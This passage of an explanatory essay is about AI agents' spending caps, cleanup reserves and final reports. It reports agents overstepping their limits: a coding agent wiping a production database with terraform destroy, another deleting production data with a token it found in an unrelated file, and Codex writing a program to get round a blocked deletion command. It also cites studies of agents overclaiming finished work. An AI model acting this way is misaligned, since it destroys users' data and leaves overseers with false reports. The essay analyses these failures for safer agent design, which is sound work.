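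Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive with the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live platform. It then said that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler, and ran `terraform destroy`. The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours later.

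In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had told the agent that this was production, and that it should delete only the new resources and show him a list first. When the agent later suggested the broader command, he thought it made sense. He blames himself, not the agent. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop.

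This agent had not hit a cap, but it was doing the work a cleanup reserve is meant for, which is finding and deleting what the run created. It had identified the duplicate resources, then used a command that took its targets from a file whose contents had changed. According to HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource*, `terraform destroy` removes all resources unless the user names specific ones with the `-target` flag.

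A small reserve could make this mistake more likely. Deleting 30 resources one at a time takes 30 turns and costs $6, while one broad command costs $0.20. Grigorev's agent chose the broad command without any budget pressure, and an agent with only five turns left would have a much stronger reason to do the same.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* describes another case, in which nobody had asked for a cleanup. A coding agent running Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, when it found a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. The volume held the production database and its backups, though the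 founder later said the data had been recovered.

### How often agents delete too much

These two cases show that h isn't zero, but not how large it is. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond a harmless request. It tested four agent products on 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. In the example shown in the paper, three of the four products deleted the passwords.

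How often an agent overstepped depended more on the product than on the model. OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products, which act more freely, did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Anthropic's coding agent. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so asking first didn't seem to reduce completion, although the researchers left out its runs that timed out.

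Telling the agent exactly what it may touch also helped. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Anthropic's coding agent with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the request stated the limits and in 15.8% when it didn't. With GLM-4.6, the rates were 0% and 17.1%. The difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where the scenarios also varied in other ways. A closing instruction that names the batch to delete is therefore probably safer than "clean up after yourself", but how much safer is unclear.

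These rates aren't estimates of h for ordinary runs, because Qu and colleagues built every scenario to contain something an agent might wrongly touch, and most oversteps would cost far less than $100,000. Human reviewers also checked a sample and judged about a quarter of the automatically flagged runs to be false alarms. Still, the reserve in the worked example stops being worthwhile when one cleanup in 390 goes badly wrong, so even a small fraction of these rates would matter.

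### Cleanup by the agent, by fixed code or by a person

A program that the developer wrote beforehand or a person, such as the shop's owner, can also do the cleanup. The table compares these options with an agent.

| | Agent | Fixed code | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model budget | $0.60 in the migration | None | None |
| Other costs | None | Writing and testing the code | Perhaps $20 for half an hour's work, plus rent until they start |
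| After a hard stop | Can't act | Can act at once | Can act once they notice |
| Unexpected leftovers | Can often deal with them | Misses them | Can deal with them, given a good record |
| Typical mistake | Deletes too much | Deletes a listed resource that someone now uses | Approves a deletion without checking it |

Fixed code is well suited to cleaning up the largest group of leftovers, which are servers, passwords and firewall openings that the harness recorded when the agent created them. It can delete each one by its identifier, so it never needs a broad command. It can also run the compensating actions a developer has listed for each step.

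Cleanup run by fixed code can fail on the first try. Terraform Essentials' *4. destroy* explains that Terraform deletes resources in reverse order of creation. If a cloud provider has marked a resource for deletion but not yet deleted it, Terraform fails to delete whatever that resource depended on, and someone has to run the command again. The cleanup program therefore needs to check the result and retry.

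The agent is most useful for cleaning up data, where the right action depends on what happened during the run. It can also explain an odd leftover to a person without deleting it.

A person should decide whether to delete anything that can't be restored, such as the old database. After his accident, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and he now reviews every plan and runs deletions himself. But approval protects the shop only if the person can see what they are approving. Grigorev had agreed to a command without seeing which resources it covered. A list of their names and contents would have shown him that the course database was included.

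### Who should control the reserve

If the agent controls the reserve, it can decide to spend the money on finishing the task instead, and sometimes it will be right. In the worked example, the reserve is worth $18.68 per run. If the agent could tell exactly which runs would finish, it would complete those and clean up after the rest, and the value would rise to $22.40. But if it always believed that it could finish, it would never clean up, and the value would fall to zero. Giving the agent control could therefore gain the company at most $3.72 per run and lose it as much as $18.68. Since models tend to recognise failure late, the possible gain does not justify the risk.

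The harness should therefore hold the money and release it under the trigger rule, only for closing actions. It can also release the money to finish the task when the developer knows in advance that finishing is cheap and safer than undoing the work, as it is just after the switchover.

A cleanup reserve also needs to be separate from permission to clean up. In Agent libOS, as Zhang explains, the budget limits how much permitted work may run but doesn't authorise any of it. Without that separation, an agent could treat the reserve as permission to delete whatever looks untidy.

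Blocking dangerous commands is a weak control. Grigorev told Rootly about a post in which Codex, blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a short program that did the same thing. He concludes that an agent shouldn't have access to production, although he accepts some of that risk in his own small project. During the wind-down, the harness could replace the agent's usual login with one that works only on resources carrying the run's tag.

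Limiting cleanup to what the run itself created changes the calculation more than better behaviour would, because the worst loss might be $50 of work instead of $100,000. Even if one cleanup in ten went wrong, accidents would cost $0.60 per run, and the reserve would easily be worth its cost. As with a lease, the harness has to exempt the new server before the switchover.

The user should decide how large the reserve may be and what should happen to half-finished work, because only they know whether they intend to continue. The shop's owner might choose to keep the complete batches, and to keep the server for a day. Fixed code would then delete the partial batch, save the list, and remove the server after that day if nobody had claimed it. Only the owner could delete the old database. Because the agent would have no cleanup to do, the harness would hold back $0.40 for the report and the largest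 step, and the agent could work until it had spent $9.60.

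## Reporting back to the user

When a run stops early, the user needs to know what state the work is in, whether or not anyone cleans up. Reporting should be considered separately from cleanup because it costs less and is less risky. In the migration, the report takes one turn, or $0.20, and the agent needs no tools to write it, so it can't delete anything by mistake. An agent that only reads has nothing to clean up, but its user still needs the findings. When Avilla's research agent paused at its cap, for example, the user had learned nothing about the market.

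An incorrect report can do harm. If the shop's owner reads that the move is complete when it isn't, they may delete the old database.

### Silent truncation

Silent truncation means returning a partial result as if it were complete. Suppose the shop's agent stops after batch six, and the harness passes on its latest message, "Batch copied and checked", as the final answer. The message is true, but the owner may well think the whole job is finished.

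An agent can also fail to pass on a notice about missing material. In the *Agent in a Bottle* run in which the agent treated 49 lines as the whole task, the file-reading tool had added a note that it had cut its output at 50 KB and that the agent could continue from line 50. The agent ignored the note, and its final output gave no sign that millions of items were missing.

Forced answers carry the same risk. When Li and colleagues' search system reaches the end of its budget, it forces an answer, and a reader can't tell that answer from one reached normally unless the harness labels it. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, has separate fields for whether an answer exists, where it came from (the agent, a recovery step or a fallback), and whether the run reached its iteration limit, because a run can reach its limit and still have an answer.

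An agent can reach its limit after it has finished the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that move around and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 attempts, but in 201 of them it didn't report this and mostly kept moving around instead. So a harness shouldn't describe every capped run as unfinished.

Some programs return an error with no result when an agent hits a cap. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes agents that hit their turn limit while calling tools. Some of the work seemed complete, but the developer couldn't retrieve the final output or even the last tool result. Catching the error and trying one more round of tool calls produced the same error. If the harness had saved each tool result as it arrived, the developer could have read the results from the log.

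### Stop messages and halt records

Docker's stop message gives the limit, the amount used and the exact setting to raise. Naming the setting helps when several budgets apply to the same agent. In test results, Docker records the budget stop separately from the verdict, so a run that produced a correct answer before it hit the cap can still pass. But the stop message contains nothing about the work, so the shop's owner would learn that the agent had spent $10 but not that six batches were in the new database.

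Bernstein's *Per-ticket cost cap* describes a fuller record. The cap applies to one ticket, an entry in a team's task tracker. When spending reaches the cap, the software refuses the next tool call and saves a file with the cost, the cap, the reason for stopping, the last tool call, any partial output and the run's ID. It also posts a comment on the ticket listing the costs, the stage reached and a suggested next step.

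The documentation's example gives the stage as "tool-call-42" and suggests reviewing the saved state, raising the cap if the work justifies it and requeuing the ticket. This shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what had happened by call 42 and whether it is safe to continue.

The comment may also never arrive. If the tracker is unreachable, Bernstein logs the failure and ends the run anyway. A cap should end the run even when the comment can't be delivered, but the harness could save the comment and send it later, since a retry uses no model budget.

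### What the harness knows and what the model knows

Both of these notices come from the harness. The alternative is a report by the model, which has different strengths.

| | Harness report | Model report |
|---|---|---|
| Based on | The log of calls, results and charges | The conversation |
| Model cost | None | One turn, or $0.20 in the migration |
| After a crash or hard stop | Still possible if the log survives | Impossible, unless the agent wrote notes earlier |
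| Good at | Which batches are complete, what the run spent, which servers exist | What the results mean, what looks doubtful, why the agent made a choice |
| Typical fault | Accurate but hard to interpret | Leaves things out or overstates success |

The agent put the 12 foreign phone numbers from batch three in a separate field. The harness's log contains the commands that did this but probably not the reason, which the agent can explain in a sentence.

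The agent may also leave actions out of its report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. A summary has to leave things out, but the missing actions could include one the user needs to know about, such as the creation of a server.

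The study also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the agent's actions. This is a concern for capped runs because a cap forces the agent to leave part of its plan undone.

### How accurately agents describe unfinished work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and the agents had instructions to explain how they had scoped the review.

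In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. After those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed in 52.8% of its reports that the review was complete, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

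These rates come from five demanding scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues note that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found much less of it in small repositories with one-line instructions and a tempting shortcut. The worst of the 14 agent set-ups took the shortcut and reported the job as done in two of 12 runs, and most never did.

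But Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents announced success after little exploration. On a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signalled completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate varied from 13% to 89% between models.

False claims are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37%. In one case, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The change that the user had asked it to update was still the old version. This kind of error is hard to spot because the agent had done each step it described. The sessions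 came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in companies. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) reports that overclaiming was the most common fault on scientists' requests, marked by model judges in 31.4% of assessments.

Developers acknowledge that models can overstate what they have finished in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion. The card for Opus 5 warns that the model can repeat subagents' claims without checking them, which matters when a cap has stopped those subagents partway through. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting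 failure, but the GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

None of these studies shows how accurate a report is when a cap has cut the run short. In Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, nine models worked on software in steps of two to four hours, with a timer they could read. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. From a sample of final reports, the researchers estimated what agents said about the steps they failed:

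| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Described the step as complete and named no shortcoming | 52% |
| Named a failing check, missing feature or other problem | 26% |
| Gave the time budget as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

Many of the 52% may be honest mistakes, because the agents couldn't see most of the tests that decided whether they had passed. Zeng and colleagues didn't score the reports of timed-out steps separately.

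In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a GPT 5.5 agent attempted 165 tasks on websites with a limit of 25 actions. Human reviewers checked 40 failed runs that used up the limit and found that the agent had completed 56% of the task on average, and never all of it. The agent claimed 100% progress in seven of the 102 failed runs, but some of those 102 ended for reasons other than the limit, so this doesn't give the rate of false claims at the cap.

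A cap could make reports better or worse. An agent that is told its budget has run out may be more likely to report unfinished work, because the cap explains why it is unfinished. But a closing instruction to give a "final answer" may lead the agent to write as if the task were complete. Researchers could test this by stopping runs at different points and comparing each report with the log. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a similar method. At successive checkpoints, it compares what a reader can learn about a task from the agent's report with what they can learn from the record of its work.

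### Combining the two reports

The logs that revealed the false claims in the reviewing jobs also contained enough information to list the unread files. A harness should therefore report whatever it can establish from its own records, and the model should explain what the harness reports.

The harness's part should come first, and the model shouldn't be able to edit it. It should include:

- whether the task finished, and which limit stopped the run
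- how much the run spent, and which setting to raise
- what the agent created, changed or deleted, and any action with an unknown outcome
- what is still running, and what it costs
- where to find the log and any partial work

In its part of the report, the model should explain the overall effect of these changes, what work remains, what it is unsure about and what the user can safely do next. Putting the harness's facts in the closing prompt helps, because the model then doesn't have to reconstruct them from a long conversation.

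Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim of success should identify what it applies to, how the agent checked it, which record supports it and what remains unchecked. An agent following this advice would write "The record counts match for batches one to five, but nobody has compared the contents" rather than "Batches one to five are correct". They also warn against avoiding false claims by retracting claims about real achievements. If the agent wrote only that "some records may not have been copied", the owner would have to investigate all ten batches.

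A second model can check the report before the user sees it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that caught 87% of unfaithful claims in their tests, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But the detector has to read the record of the work as well as the report, so the check could cost more than writing the report and would need its own share of the budget.

### A report for the migration

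Suppose the shop's owner has chosen to let the agent work until it has spent $9.60 and to have fixed code do the cleanup. The agent is five turns into batch six when it reaches that amount. The cleanup program deletes the partial batch, and the agent uses one more turn for its report.

> The migration is not complete. It stopped near its $10 spending cap on Friday at 6 p.m. The following details come from the harness. The run spent $9.80, including this report. Batches 1 to 5 of 10 are in the new database, and their record counts match the old one. The cleanup program deleted the partial copy of batch 6 and checked that none of it remains. Every action has a known outcome. The new server is still running and costs $0.50 an hour. The cleanup program will delete it on Saturday at 6 p.m. unless you ask to keep it. Finishing would cost about $8.80 more in model usage, and a cap of $20 would leave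 some room. The remaining details come from the agent. The shop still uses the old database, which has every record, so customers can keep ordering. Batches 6 to 10, the full comparison and the switchover remain. Nobody has compared the contents of the copied records, and some may be out of date if customers have changed their details since the copy. Twelve foreign phone numbers in batch 3 didn't fit the phone field and are in a separate field, so someone needs to check that the application can read them there. You can safely continue the migration, or delete the new server and copy the five batches again later for about $7.00. It is not yet safe to switch the application over or delete the old database.

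The $8.80 consists of $0.60 for checks on resuming, $7.00 for five batches, $1.00 for the final comparison and switchover, and $0.20 for another report. The harness calculates it from the average cost of the earlier batches, because models tend to underestimate how much work remains.

If a hard stop had prevented the agent from writing its part, the owner would still have received the harness's part. The developer could also have prepared the safety advice for each stage of the migration, so that only the phone numbers would have been missing.

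### Whether to reserve budget for the report

The case for holding back $0.40 for the migration's report depends on how much the model can add to the log.

Suppose that 120 of every 1,000 runs are unfinished when the reserve begins, and that five of those would have finished if they had spent the reserve on the task. A finished task is worth $50, as before. Suppose also that working out the state of a stopped run takes $20 of someone's time without a report, $8 with a log-based report, and $5 with both a log-based report and the model's report.

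| Per 1,000 runs | No report | Log only | Log and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped runs | 115 | 115 | 120 |
| Cost of working out their state | $2,300 | $920 | $600 |
| Value of tasks the reserve prevented | $0 | $0 | $250 |
| Total cost | $2,300 | $920 | $850 |

Most of the saving comes from the log-based report, which needs no reserve. The model's report saves only another $70. If one in ten of the model's reports misled the reader and each cost another $20 to correct, the total would rise to $1,090, which is more than the company would spend using the log alone.

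The log is much less useful when the work consists of reading and judgement, because a list of web searches doesn't include the agent's conclusions. If the log-based report on such a run still left $18 of work, the total would be $2,070 with the log alone and $1,090 with the model's report, even counting the misleading reports. A reserve is easy to justify for these runs, and the agent should use it to separate what it has found from what it hasn't yet checked.

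An agent can also write its report as it goes. If the shop's agent adds a line to a status file after each batch, in the same turn as its other work, the note about the phone numbers already exists when the agent hits the cap. The harness can send the latest notes with its own report, even after a crash. The notes may be one batch out of date, but the log records the missing batch. On a long research task, the agent can update a draft after every few sources instead.

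A report generated from the logs is enough when the steps are uniform and the harness records each result, when the agent has kept good notes, or when another program will resume the run without a person reading anything. It is also the only suitable report for an agent that may be following an attacker's instructions, since the harness shouldn't give that agent another turn. For other runs that a person will have to pick up, the developer should reserve some of the budget for the model to write a report.
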